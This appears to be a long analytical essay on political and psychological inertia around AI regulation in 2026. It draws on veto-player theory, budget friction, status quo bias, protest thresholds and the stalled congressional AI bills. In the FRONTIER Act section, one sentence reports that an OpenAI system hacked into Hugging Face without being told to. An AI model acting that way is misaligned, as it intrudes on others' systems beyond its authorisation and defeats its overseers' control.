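This objection is weaker for laws. In an influential 2000 article, the political scientist Paul Pierson argued that path dependence is stronger in politics than in markets. When a law is bad, nobody can offer a competing one for people to switch to. Politicians who face an election in two years gain little from a reform whose benefits take ten years to appear, and groups that profit from a rule can use the money to defend it.

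American AI policy may already show a mild form of this. The Commerce Department's small Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests AI models. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a House committee approved a bill in June to write the center into law. A Senate bill in September would have put a new AI Safety Board in the same department. Expanding an existing department is cheaper than creating a new one, but every addition makes it harder to move the work elsewhere later.

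### Veto points

In *Veto Players* (2002), George Tsebelis starts from the premise that a policy changes only if everyone with the power to block the change prefers the new policy. Adding another person with a veto can never make change easier, and it makes no difference if that person's views fall between those of existing veto holders. The number of veto holders is therefore a poor measure of how hard it is to change a country's policies, and the distance between their views is more useful.

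Keith Krehbiel applied similar reasoning to the United States in *Pivotal Politics* (1998). A simple majority can pass most bills in the Senate, but 60 of the 100 senators must usually agree to end debate first. If the president vetoes the bill, two-thirds of each house must vote to override the veto.

Suppose a scale of AI regulation runs from 0 (no rules) to 100 (very strict rules), and current law is at 20. Everyone prefers whichever option is closer to their own ideal. The senators stand in a line, starting with the one who wants the strictest rules.

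| | Ideal | Choice between a bill at 50 and current law | Choice between a bill at 35 and current law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51st senator | 60 | Bill | Bill |
| 60th senator | 30 | Current law | Bill |
| 67th senator | 15 | Current law | Current law |
| President | 5 | Current law | Current law |

The bill at 50 has a majority but fails because the 60th senator will not vote to end debate. Its sponsors weaken it to 35 and win that senator over. The president vetoes the weaker bill, and the 67th senator refuses to override him. The president cannot loosen the law either, because the 41 strictest senators can keep debate going on any bill to loosen it. Current law stays at 20 even though at least 60 senators want something stricter. Krehbiel calls the range of policies that survive this way the "gridlock interval".

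Party numbers give a rough idea of where the real Senate stands. Republicans held 53 seats before the November 2026 election and the Democratic caucus held 47, according to *Midterms map shows Senate before and after* (Stanton and Bickerton, 2026). *Mary Peltola wins Alaska Senate election in final Democratic flip* (Hanson, 2026) reports that the new Democratic caucus will have 56 members, including two who are not formally Democrats. If the whole caucus supported an AI bill, it would need four Republican votes to end debate, down from 13. Overriding a veto would take two-thirds of the House and, if every senator voted, 11 Senate Republicans, down from 20.

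The veto is therefore the harder obstacle. In September President Trump dismissed calls for AI guardrails and said that all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT", according to CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026). But Touchberry (2026), in *Congress faces AI test as debate explodes over industry regulation*, found lawmakers "all over the map" on AI even within their own parties, so some Democrats might vote no and more than a few Republicans might vote yes.

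Krehbiel's theory also implies that one party's control of the presidency and both houses should not end gridlock, since the majority party rarely holds 60 Senate seats. David Mayhew's count of major American laws after 1946 supports this. He found that Congress passed about as many when the parties split control as when one party had full control.

### Friction

Veto points explain why a law stays the same, but not why it sometimes changes a great deal at once. Bryan Jones and Frank Baumgartner studied this in *The Politics of Attention* (2005), using American federal budgets since the 1940s. They divided spending into dozens of categories and calculated each category's annual change, adjusted for inflation.

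Jones and Baumgartner found that most budgets barely changed from year to year, while moderate changes were rarer than a bell curve would predict and huge increases and cuts were far more common. Statisticians call a distribution with so many extreme values "fat-tailed". If officials responded each year to many separate pieces of news, and in proportion to each, the changes would roughly follow a bell curve, with many moderate changes and almost no enormous ones. On a bell curve, only about one change in 16,000 is more than four standard deviations from the average (the standard deviation measures the typical spread).

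Friction can cause an institution to do nothing for years and then make a large change all at once. Suppose a problem gets one point worse every year. A legislature that responded smoothly would tighten the law by one point a year. A legislature that found acting so difficult that it waited until it was ten points behind would do nothing for nine years and then tighten the law by ten points. Both would end the decade with the same law, but an observer in the ninth year would think the second legislature was incapable of acting.

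A fat tail can come from uneven events as well as from friction, since a war can multiply a defence budget under any system. Jones, Tracy Sulkin and Heather Larsen published better evidence of friction in 2003, when they compared several American institutions and found the fattest tails where decisions were hardest to reach. Election results were fairly close to a bell curve, while budgets were very far from one. Since all these institutions faced the same wars and recessions, uneven events alone cannot explain the difference.

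Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, described Congress in similar terms in September: "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment." ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026), which quotes him, contrasts the lack of action on AI with Washington's quick response to the 2008 financial crisis and the COVID-19 pandemic. If friction is the main problem, campaigners may be having an effect for years before anyone can see it. But a campaign that is having no effect also has a reason to believe this, and we cannot distinguish the two cases from the budget data.

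### Policy drift

A law's effects can change while its text stays the same. The political scientist Jacob Hacker called this "policy drift" in 2004, in work on American social insurance. For example, a minimum wage fixed in dollars buys less every year that prices rise. People who want to lower it in real terms can do so without repealing the law, by blocking updates to it, and a single veto point may be enough for that. Hacker's argument implies that observers must look at what a law does, because a legislature's voting record may show no change.

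Rules on AI can drift toward covering too much or too little. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, a measure of computing work. President Trump rescinded the order in 2025. If the threshold had stayed in force, it would have covered more and more ordinary models as companies bought more chips. It would also have missed some powerful models as developers learned to get the same ability from less computation. The pacing problem makes such drift more likely, but a threshold would drift less if an agency could adjust it by itself.

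Drift can eventually end a deadlock. In the example of the senators, suppose AI becomes so much more dangerous that a law that used to give protection worth 20 now gives 0. The 67th senator, whose ideal is 15, used to prefer current law to anything stricter, but now he prefers any bill below 30 to current law. A bill at 25 could therefore survive a veto, even though no senator has changed his mind about how much protection he wants.

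### Structural inertia in organisations

Inertia in agencies and companies may also be a by-product of what customers and citizens want. The sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman argued in 1984 that people favour organisations that do the same thing reliably and can account for what they did. A hospital or a bank achieves this through fixed routines, which are hard to change. On their theory, organisations that constantly rebuild themselves tend to fail, so the ones that survive are mostly inert.

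The theory predicts that a major reorganisation is dangerous even when it is a good idea, because for a while the organisation is as clumsy as a new one. Terry Amburgey, Dawn Kelly and William Barnett (1993) found that Finnish newspapers that changed their content or frequency were more likely to close soon afterwards, though the danger then faded. Heather Haveman (1992) found, however, that Californian savings banks often did better when they moved into related business after new technology, new laws and high interest rates had transformed their market. Change seems to be less risky when the old routine has already stopped working and the new one uses skills the staff have.

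An agency that tests AI models faces the same trade-off. If it runs the same tests on every model, it can compare the results and defend them in court. But developers may learn to pass those tests, and the tests may miss abilities that models gained after the agency wrote the tests. An agency that rewrote its tests every month would avoid both problems, but companies could reasonably complain that nobody knew what the standard was.

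### Lobbying

On Olson's theory, a few firms already have an advantage over a large public, and veto points add to it. Suppose a bill has to get through five stages, such as two committees, two floor votes and a president's signature, and has an 80% chance at each. Its chance of becoming law is 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 33%. An opponent who halves the bill's chance at one committee halves its overall chance, to about 16%. Opponents can therefore concentrate their resources on one stage, while supporters have to do well at all five.

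Money matters less than this suggests, at least in any one policy dispute. In *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Baumgartner and four colleagues followed 98 issues that lobbyists had worked on in Washington. The side with more resources won only slightly more often than the other, and policy had not changed after four years on more than half of the issues. One of their explanations is that the rich and well organised had shaped existing policy in earlier disputes, so they did not have to win again.

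Industry obstruction alone does not explain the politics of AI in September 2026. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said the industry had to slow down, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed. Rahm Emanuel, President Obama's former chief of staff, said he had never seen an industry ask for regulation before, according to *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026). OpenAI was the company most supportive of talks in the Senate Commerce Committee, according to *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026).

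An executive who calls for rules in general can still oppose each particular rule. On 29 September Trump and a group of technology executives signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which made each company responsible for developing its own technology safely. The signatories added only that turning the steps into law might make sense over time. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reports that Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, left the same meeting praising the industry's principles and its "robust internal controls", without committing to any legislation. A voluntary promise can lead to a law, but politicians who don't want a law can also cite the promise as an alternative.

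### Congress before the November 2026 election

Congress passed no law on frontier AI before the election, though its members had written plenty of bills. Earlier, in 2024, a bipartisan group of senators had recommended spending at least $32 billion over three years on developing AI and making it safer, but there was little follow-up.

In the House, the main attempt began on 4 June, when Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released a draft called the Great American AI Act. According to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, the bill would have required large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. In return, it would have barred states for three years from regulating the development of AI models, an example of preemption, in which national law overrides state law.

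Bargains like this can break a deadlock, because each side gives way on the issue it cares about less, but this one drew opposition on both issues. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) records a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

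On 23 July, Obernolte, Trahan and others introduced the FRONTIER Act. Its main requirements included independent audits, reports of serious incidents and assessments of catastrophic risk, with heavier duties for larger developers (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). That summer, an OpenAI system hacked into another AI company, Hugging Face, without anyone telling it to. Representative Suhas Subramanyam responded by asking for new rules on containing models and a committee vote in September (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

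AI bills in the House lost the most momentum after leaving committee. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that 11 AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. Speaker Johnson, who has great control over what the House votes on, had largely deferred to the White House on AI.

The House did find time to vote on an AI issue. On 16 September it passed a bill that would require state regulators to consider charging data centres the full cost of the new power they need, but not to impose the charge. News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) called the measure "relatively toothless" and the only action Congress could plausibly take before the election.

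In the Senate, two sponsors tried to use unanimous consent, which lets a bill pass at once if no senator objects. John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, requested it on 16 September for his AI Emergency Button Act, which would have required advanced models to have a "kill switch" under the developer's control. The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) has a misleading headline, because the Senate never voted; one Republican, Rand Paul, objected. He asked whether doctors would have to build kill switches into software that checks prescriptions, and proposed a committee to study superintelligence. Kennedy declined because another study could mean more delay.

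Warner tried the same route on 29 September with the bill for an AI Safety Board. It would have required developers to give the board access to a frontier model at least 45 days before release and to report the most urgent incidents within 72 hours. This time Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, objected. He said the bill gave the board and the Commerce Department too much power and that he wanted a role for independent judges. He also said any federal standard must deal with the "patchwork" of state laws. He was working on his own bill with the Republican leader, John Thune, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar.

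A bill blocked by an objection to unanimous consent can still pass by the ordinary route, but that takes time on the Senate floor and usually 60 votes. In mid-September, Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, described the window before the election as "essentially shut". Kennedy himself told them that a broader AI bill would be impossible before the election and probably also in the weeks after it. Neither Bernie Sanders's proposal to ban superintelligence nor a bipartisan safety bill from the Republican Josh Hawley had a date for a vote.

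### Telling inertia from disagreement

Warner said he had not met a single member of either party who thought Congress should do nothing. Congress's failure to act may still not be inertia, because people can all want a law and disagree about what it should contain. Suppose 80 senators want some law on frontier AI. Thirty want a powerful safety board, 25 want companies to be liable for harm, and 25 want one national standard that overrides state laws. If each group prefers no law to either of the other groups' laws, no bill gets more than 30 votes. Abolishing the 60-vote rule would not help in that case, because the Senate's procedure is not the obstacle.

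If each group preferred either of the other bills to no bill, any of the three could pass with 80 votes. If none passed, that would be inertia, caused by nobody bringing one to a vote.

Paul and Cruz disagreed with the bills they stopped, and both gave reasons that a reasonable opponent of hasty regulation might give. But their objections don't show what the other 98 senators thought, and Kennedy's and Warner's bills might have had 70 supporters or 35. The House bills are better evidence of inertia, since committees had studied and approved them before the bills stalled. Still, the Speaker may have kept them off the floor on purpose, because he agreed with the president or wanted to spare his members an awkward vote before an election.

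Low expectations probably made Congress even slower to act on AI. When reporters asked Rick Scott, a Republican senator from Florida, about AI, he listed other things Congress had failed to finish, such as a budget. A senator who expects every AI bill to fail has little reason to spend weeks negotiating one, and if most senators reason this way, the bills will fail even if those senators like them.

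Recorded votes would largely settle whether disagreement or inertia holds bills up. If a bill reached the floor and lost, disagreement would be the better explanation in that case. If it passed easily after months of waiting, inertia caused the delay, unless its sponsors had changed it substantially in the meantime or an accident had changed senators' minds.

### The export controls of June 2026

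While these bills waited, another part of the same government restricted two frontier models in a day. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter about its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Associated Press' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) reported the same day that the company had switched them off. Anthropic had widely released Fable only that week.

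The letter was a kind of export control called an "is-informed" letter, which informs one company that it now needs a licence for something it could previously do freely. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic needed a licence before giving any foreign person access, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans, as Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported for Reuters. The department first allowed some trusted partners back, then lifted the controls completely on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them.

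The Commerce Department could move this fast mainly because Congress had done the slow work of passing a law years earlier. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gave the executive broad power over sensitive technology and exempted the use of that power from the usual duty to invite public comments and from most of the ordinary lawsuits against federal agencies. The department had already used such letters in 2022 to restrict Nvidia's sales of advanced AI chips to China. In June 2026 the secretary, Howard Lutnick, signed the letter without needing anyone else's vote. Other departments did not formally review it. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026).

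The department could also act quickly because it had to stop only one company, Anthropic, which ran both models on computers it controlled and complied within hours. The same letter would have done little to stop the use of a model that thousands of people had already downloaded. DW reported that OpenAI then received a request to limit the release of its next model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners. A request may be enough when a company has just seen a rival lose its two best products.

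Veto points then protect an order like this one. If most members of Congress had disliked it, they would have needed a new law to cancel it, which the president could have vetoed. The rules that stop a majority from regulating AI also stop it from undoing what the president does about AI under his existing powers.

Acting quickly had drawbacks, though. A slower process would probably have revealed that the company could not tell foreigners from Americans, and American customers might not have lost access. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called the use of export law unprecedented and reported doubts about whether that law covers people who merely use a model. The government did not publish the order, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes, so outsiders could not judge the reasons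 for it. The order also did not set a general rule for other companies to follow.

The episode suggests that slow government alone does not explain Washington's failure to regulate AI. Trump's administration opposed most new rules on AI companies in principle, yet it acted within a day when it saw a threat to national security. In September the administration did not want a law, and Congress lacked the votes, or at least the confidence, to pass one without its support.

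### Changing what happens by default

Congress can also act quickly when doing nothing becomes unbearable. In September 2008 the Bush administration asked for $700 billion to rescue the banks. The House voted the plan down on 29 September, the stock market fell sharply, and four days later the House passed a revised version. The rules were the same for both votes, but the harm from doing nothing had become obvious to members who had voted no.

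Lawmakers can sometimes build this effect into a law without the harm of a crisis, for example by including an expiry date. The three-year limit on state AI laws in Obernolte and Trahan's draft would have lapsed unless Congress renewed it, so after three years inaction would have favoured the states instead of the companies. Both sides would have had a reason to come back and negotiate before then.

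Another method is to require permission in advance, so that delay keeps a product off the market, as it did with thalidomide in the United States. AI developers, by contrast, can usually release a model unless somebody stops them, so the model stays on sale while officials deliberate. A licensing law would give the developer the strongest reason to want a fast decision, but an understaffed agency could delay a harmless model as easily as a dangerous one.

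## Why individuals are slow to act

Individuals, like members of Congress, put off changes they say they want. In October 2026, 66% of Americans wanted more regulation of AI and 12% wanted less, according to Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Yet the national walkout to freeze AI drew only about two dozen people to OpenAI's office. Many people had more pressing worries, such as inflation, but even committed supporters can stay home for other reasons.

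### Status quo bias

Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988), in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, gave 486 students a questionnaire of imaginary decisions. In one, the student inherits money and chooses among shares in a moderately risky company, shares in a riskier one and two kinds of government bond. Some students read that they could invest the money from scratch. Others read that much of it was already in one of the four investments, and that moving it would cost almost nothing. Students picked an investment more often when the money was already in it.

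Samuelson and Zeckhauser used a hypothetical election to show the size of status quo bias, though they did not claim to explain real elections. If two candidates were equally popular, the incumbent would win by 59% to 41%. With four equally popular candidates, the incumbent would get 38.5% and each challenger 20.5%. The bias was stronger when there were more options and weaker when people had a clear preference. Someone who is sure that AI is dangerous should therefore show little of it. It could matter more for people who mildly prefer regulation, especially if campaigners offer them a ban, a pause, a treaty and a licensing law all at once.

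The finding has held up fairly well. Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the status quo bias*, repeated four of the original questions with two groups of just over 300 Americans. They found strong evidence of the bias in three, including the investment question, but not in a choice of car colour. They also cite a survey of about 1,500 electricity customers, in which about 60% preferred the service they had, however reliable it was. Some of those customers may simply have adapted to their service, for example by buying a generator.

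### Omission bias

Omission bias is a tendency to prefer harm caused by inaction over equal or smaller harm caused by action. Ritov and Baron (1990), in *Reluctance to vaccinate*, asked people to imagine that a flu epidemic would kill 10 in every 10,000 children. A vaccine would prevent the flu but kill some children itself. Most people would accept the vaccine only if it killed well under 9 in 10,000. A parent who refused a vaccine that killed 5 in 10,000 would double her child's risk of death.

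In *Omission Bias and Pertussis Vaccination*, Asch, Baron and colleagues looked for the bias in real decisions by surveying readers of a magazine that had published articles for and against the whooping cough vaccine. Parents who did not vaccinate were more likely to show omission bias, but also more likely to think the vaccine was more dangerous than the disease. That belief may have influenced their choice more than any reluctance to act did.

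Connolly and Reb, in *Omission bias in vaccination decisions*, doubt that the early studies found a general omission bias. When they made the vaccine and the disease equally risky, a clear majority chose to vaccinate. People mostly seemed to avoid the outcome they expected to regret more, which led some to vaccinate and others not to. Baron and Ritov replied in 2004 with evidence that some people lean towards inaction and others towards action. Omission bias therefore seems real but less general than status quo bias.

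Status quo bias and omission bias are easy to confuse because doing nothing usually leaves things as they are. Ritov and Baron (1992), in *Status-quo and omission bias*, separated them with cases in which something would change unless a person acted. People still tended to prefer inaction. AI is such a case, because companies will keep releasing more capable models if nobody stops them. A person who wanted the world to stay the same would therefore have a reason to join a protest, while one who disliked acting would stay at home.

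### Defaults

A default is what happens to people who make no choice. Xiao and colleagues describe a natural experiment in New Jersey and Pennsylvania, where drivers could pay less for car insurance by giving up part of their right to sue. Pennsylvania drivers had the full right by default, and 75% kept it. New Jersey drivers had a limited right unless they paid extra for the full one, and only 20% did.

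This is the best supported of the three effects. In 2019, Jon Jachimowicz and colleagues combined 58 studies of defaults and found a large average effect, although a few defaults made no difference or backfired.

Defaults can affect political participation too. Until 1927, members of many British trade unions paid a small sum towards the Labour Party unless they opted out. A Conservative government then changed the law so that members had to opt in, and the number affiliated to Labour through their unions fell from about 3.2 million to 2 million. When a Labour government reversed the rule in 1946, the number rose sharply again. But people who pay because they never opted out may not care much about the cause. AI campaigns have no such default, since people have to decide to march or write a letter.

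### Leaving it to others

Olson's theory predicts that a selfish person will leave the campaigning to others. Economists test this with a game in which each of four players receives 20 tokens and can keep them or put them in a common pot. Each player then receives 0.4 tokens for every token in the pot, so contributing one token leaves the giver 0.6 tokens worse off but returns 1.6 tokens to the group. If everyone gives everything, each player ends with 32 tokens. A player who keeps all 20 while the other three give everything ends with 20 + 0.4 × 60 = 44.

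Real players are less selfish than this suggests. They typically give about half their tokens at first, then give less in later rounds. In 2001 Urs Fischbacher, Simon Gächter and Ernst Fehr asked players how much they would give for each amount the others might give. About 30% would always keep everything, but about half would give more if the others did. People in the second group may stay out of a campaign because they believe nobody else will join.

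### Misjudging what other people want

That belief is often wrong. Psychologists call it "pluralistic ignorance" when most members of a group misjudge what the others think. Sparkman and colleagues (2022), in *Americans experience a false social reality by underestimating popular climate policy support*, asked 6,119 Americans how many of their fellow citizens supported major climate policies. Actual support ranged from 66% to 80%, depending on the policy, but the average guess was 37% to 43%. People in every state and every group the researchers examined underestimated support, and conservatives underestimated it the most.

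There seems to be no equally direct study of opinion on AI. The closest may be Law, Syropoulos and colleagues' *Actual and Perceived Concern for Future Generations* (2026), which found that Americans also underestimate how much others care about people not yet born. A pollster could easily fill the gap by asking people whether they want more regulation of AI and what share of the country they think agrees with them. If the average guess were close to 66%, pluralistic ignorance could not explain much of the public's inaction. There would also be much less need for the "common knowledge" that the Future of Life Institute hopes to create with its statement on superintelligence.

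Correcting the mistake does not always change what people do. When researchers told people in several countries how many others shared their concern about climate change, it made them slightly more willing to voice their own opinion but had almost no other effect. A correction had more effect in Saudi Arabia, where Leonardo Bursztyn, Alessandra González and David Yanagizawa-Drott found that most young married men in Riyadh privately supported women working outside the home but underestimated how many other men did. After learning the truth, 32% signed their wives up for a job-matching service, compared with 23% of the men who were not told. Those men had probably held back largely for fear of their neighbours' disapproval. Supporting AI regulation risks little disapproval in most places, so a similar correction might have less effect.

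### Thresholds

The American sociologist Mark Granovetter showed in 1978 that two almost identical groups can behave very differently. In his model, each person has a threshold, the number of others who must already be protesting before that person joins. In a group of 100 people with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, the person with threshold 0 starts alone. The person with threshold 1 then joins, which makes two protesters, enough for the person with threshold 2 to join. This continues until all 100 are protesting.

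Now suppose that the person with threshold 1 has threshold 2 instead. The first person still starts, but nobody else will join until two people are protesting, so the protest ends with one person. An observer might conclude that the first crowd was furious and the second was content, although 99 of the 100 people were the same.

For a large population, let F(x) be the share of people who would join once a share x was protesting. A protest that starts from nothing grows until it reaches the first point where

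F(x) = x

Suppose protest thresholds in two cities follow bell curves with the same average, 25% of the population, but the standard deviation is 12 percentage points in the first city and 13 in the second. In the first city, about 2% of people protest without waiting for anyone, a few others follow, and the protest stops at about 4%. In the second, nearly 3% start, and the protest grows slowly until it includes about a tenth of the city, then speeds up until almost everyone has joined. A poll that measured only the average willingness to protest would find no difference between the cities.

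If real protests work like this, even participants will struggle to predict them. The economist Timur Kuran used a similar model to explain why the 1989 revolutions in eastern Europe surprised nearly everyone. He cited a survey from a few months after the Berlin Wall fell, in which 76% of East Germans said the revolution had taken them completely by surprise. The model is hard to refute, though, because nobody can observe thresholds in advance, and after any surprise a theorist can find a set of thresholds that fits.

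The model also assumes that a bigger crowd attracts people. Davide Cantoni, David Yang and two colleagues tested this before a march for democracy in Hong Kong in 2016. They asked university students how many of their fellow students would attend, then told some of them how many planned to. Students who learned that the number was higher than they had thought became less likely to march, like Olson's free riders. The study covered one march and students at one university, but it suggests that campaigners who predict an enormous turnout could reduce it. Yudkowsky and Soares's conditional pledge to march is a sensible response to Granovetter's problem but less useful against free riding, because someone who sees 100,000 names may decide that one more is unnecessary.

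### The issue-attention cycle

A campaign also has to keep people's attention. In 1972 the economist Anthony Downs described a five-stage cycle in public attention to a problem. At first only specialists care about the problem. Then a dramatic event alarms the public, which is confident that somebody can fix it quickly. In the third stage people learn how much a solution would cost and who would have to give something up. Interest falls in the fourth stage because some people become discouraged, others feel threatened and others get bored. By the final stage another issue has replaced the problem in public attention, although people still pay the old problem more attention than they did before the alarm.

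Downs thought the public lost interest mainly in problems that hurt a minority, arose from arrangements that benefited many others, and were not exciting enough to stay in the news. Job losses from AI fit this description as long as they affect only a few occupations. The risk of extinction does not, because extinction would affect everyone and new models keep AI in the news. But people can get used to repeated warnings, especially if each new model arrives without a disaster.

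Public alarm can still be useful despite the cycle. Downs pointed out that governments often create agencies and programmes while public interest is high, and that these survive after it falls. The US Environmental Protection Agency, founded in 1970 at the height of public concern about pollution, still exists.

### Inertia or different expectations

People who don't expect AI to become very powerful have little reason to act. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared Anthropic's staff with American adults in August 2026. It found that 91% of staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. Over half of staff also expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, but only 5% of American workers expected this of their own jobs.

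The two surveys are not perfectly comparable. According to Park's Korean summary (2026), *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구*, 10,980 adults from an online panel and 1,334 staff took part. Depending on the question, 12% to 21% of the public answered "don't know", and the researchers left those answers out. Staff could skip questions but had no "don't know" option. The public's figure also rose from 39% to 44% when the pollster repeated the survey in September.

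Different expectations probably explain some of the public's inaction, since someone who thinks AI will remain a useful office tool has no reason to protest against it. But they cannot explain all of it, because even if everyone who answered "don't know" expected no such discovery, the August figure would still mean that about 80 million adults expect one. Many of them may welcome it, since it could be a cure for cancer.

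Fear is widespread too. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but they were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind other countries to reduce that risk. Someone who fears AI but fears a Chinese lead more is making a choice, and a campaign that treats such people as lazy or badly informed will probably not persuade them.

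Sacher and colleagues found that in both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. If the public came to share the expectations of Anthropic's staff, more people might worry about jobs without becoming any quicker to act. But expectations alone do not make people resist AI, since Anthropic's employees have the highest expectations and build the technology.

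### Silence inside institutions

Some people inside AI companies want change and are well placed to ask for it. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a November Axios report based on more than two dozen sources. According to the report, many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies can safely release their most capable models. Staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use and even whether to train new ones.

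Employees can lose a lot by speaking outside the company. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. The company dropped the condition after journalists reported it. Ordinary firms have milder versions of the problem. Frances Milliken, Elizabeth Morrison and Patricia Hewlin interviewed 40 employees in various industries for a 2003 study, and 85% recalled at least one time they had felt unable to raise an important concern with their boss. Many feared being seen as troublemakers. If several colleagues stay silent for this reason, each may conclude that the others are not worried, which is pluralistic ignorance on a smaller scale.

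Staff who do speak up may still defer to their managers. In January 1986, engineers at the company that made the space shuttle's booster rockets advised against launching Challenger in very cold weather. NASA officials objected, and the engineers' managers reversed the advice. The engineers had no power to stop the launch, and the shuttle broke apart the next day, killing all seven people aboard.

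Senior people can free-ride too. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (2026), Soares says leaders of AI companies admit that superintelligence might destroy humanity, but argue that they cannot stop the race and can at least run it more safely than their competitors. He replies that anyone who takes this position must do everything possible to change the circumstances. An individual researcher can reason as the leaders do: if she resigns, someone less careful may take her job. She may be right, but if all the careful researchers reason this way, they will never learn what leaving together would have achieved.

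Government officials have their own reasons for caution. In 2022 and 2023 surveys, many local American officials felt unprepared to make decisions about AI, and officials who do not understand a technology tend to defer to people who seem to. Officials also fear blame. One who restricts a harmless product will hear from an angry company, but if she does nothing and a disaster follows, she shares the blame with everyone else who did nothing. A drug regulator has the opposite incentive, since people will blame her for a dangerous medicine she approved. Fear of blame can therefore make an agency too strict where products need approval and too lenient where they do not.

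### When staying put is reasonable

People who keep to the status quo may have good reasons. Xiao and colleagues list several: change can be expensive, its results are uncertain, and an arrangement's past success is some evidence that it works. Samuelson and Zeckhauser give an example of status quo bias from West Germany, where the government had to move a small town to make way for a mine. The residents rejected dozens of modern plans and chose one very like the old town, with its winding streets. They may have chosen it because they loved the town as it was.

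Such reasons explain the experimental results less easily, because the questions ruled out large switching costs and gave the same information about every option. But participants may still have assumed that they would know more about an investment or job they already had.

In 2006, the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a "reversal test", which is to ask someone who opposes a change in one direction whether he would support a change in the other. For example, someone who thinks AI companies should not have to slow down could be asked whether the government should pay them to speed up. If he rejects both, he should be able to explain why the present speed is about right. He may have an answer, such as the disruption any change would cause, but if he has none, status quo bias becomes a more likely explanation.

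Real policies rarely let us tell the two explanations apart. Stockholm introduced a charge for driving into the city as a trial in 2006. Only about a third of residents had supported it beforehand, but after several months of the charge, a majority voted to keep it. The charge did reduce traffic, and residents may have changed their minds because they learned this or because the charge had become the status quo.

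A better test would be an experiment in which researchers describe an imaginary country and tell half the participants that it already licenses frontier AI models, and the other half that it does not. To stop participants from assuming that the existing rule had been shown to work, the researchers could add that the country had chosen it by drawing lots a week earlier. If more people still favoured licensing when it was the existing rule, that would be evidence of bias. The researchers could then offer a one-year trial that was easy to reverse. People who had been cautious because they feared an irreversible mistake should become more willing to change the rule.

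Finding out why people who want regulation do nothing would require a different experiment. Researchers could give some of them a finished letter that they could send to their representative with one click, and give others the same letter with accurate figures on how many people agreed with them. If many people in the first group sent the letter, effort had been the main obstacle. If only the second group did, misjudging how many people agreed with them would be a better explanation. If hardly anyone in either group sent it, most of them probably did not want regulation very much.

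## Public pressure on nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons have drawn far more protesters than AI has. Protests peaked around 1960 and again in the early 1980s. The Partial Test Ban Treaty followed in 1963, and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in 1987. But the governments that signed them had other reasons to do so, and historians still disagree about how much the protesters contributed.

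### Fallout and baby teeth

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. The explosion was more than twice as powerful as the bomb's designers expected. Fallout, the radioactive dust from the explosion, sickened people on nearby islands and the 23 crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died. Other tests spread smaller amounts around the world. Parents worried most about strontium-90, which behaves like calcium in the body. It fell on pasture, passed into cows' milk and collected in children's bones and teeth. Strontium-90 takes 28.7 years to decay by half.

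In August 1958 the biochemist Herman Kalckar proposed measuring children's exposure to nuclear fallout through their baby teeth, which fall out naturally. A committee of scientists and residents in St. Louis began collecting teeth a few months later. *Incisors in the heartland* (Mangano, 2011) describes how volunteers handed out forms and gave children a button that read "I Gave My Tooth to Science". By 1970 the survey had collected more than 300,000 teeth. Measurements suggested that St. Louis children born in 1963 had 50 times as much strontium-90 in their teeth as those born in 1950.

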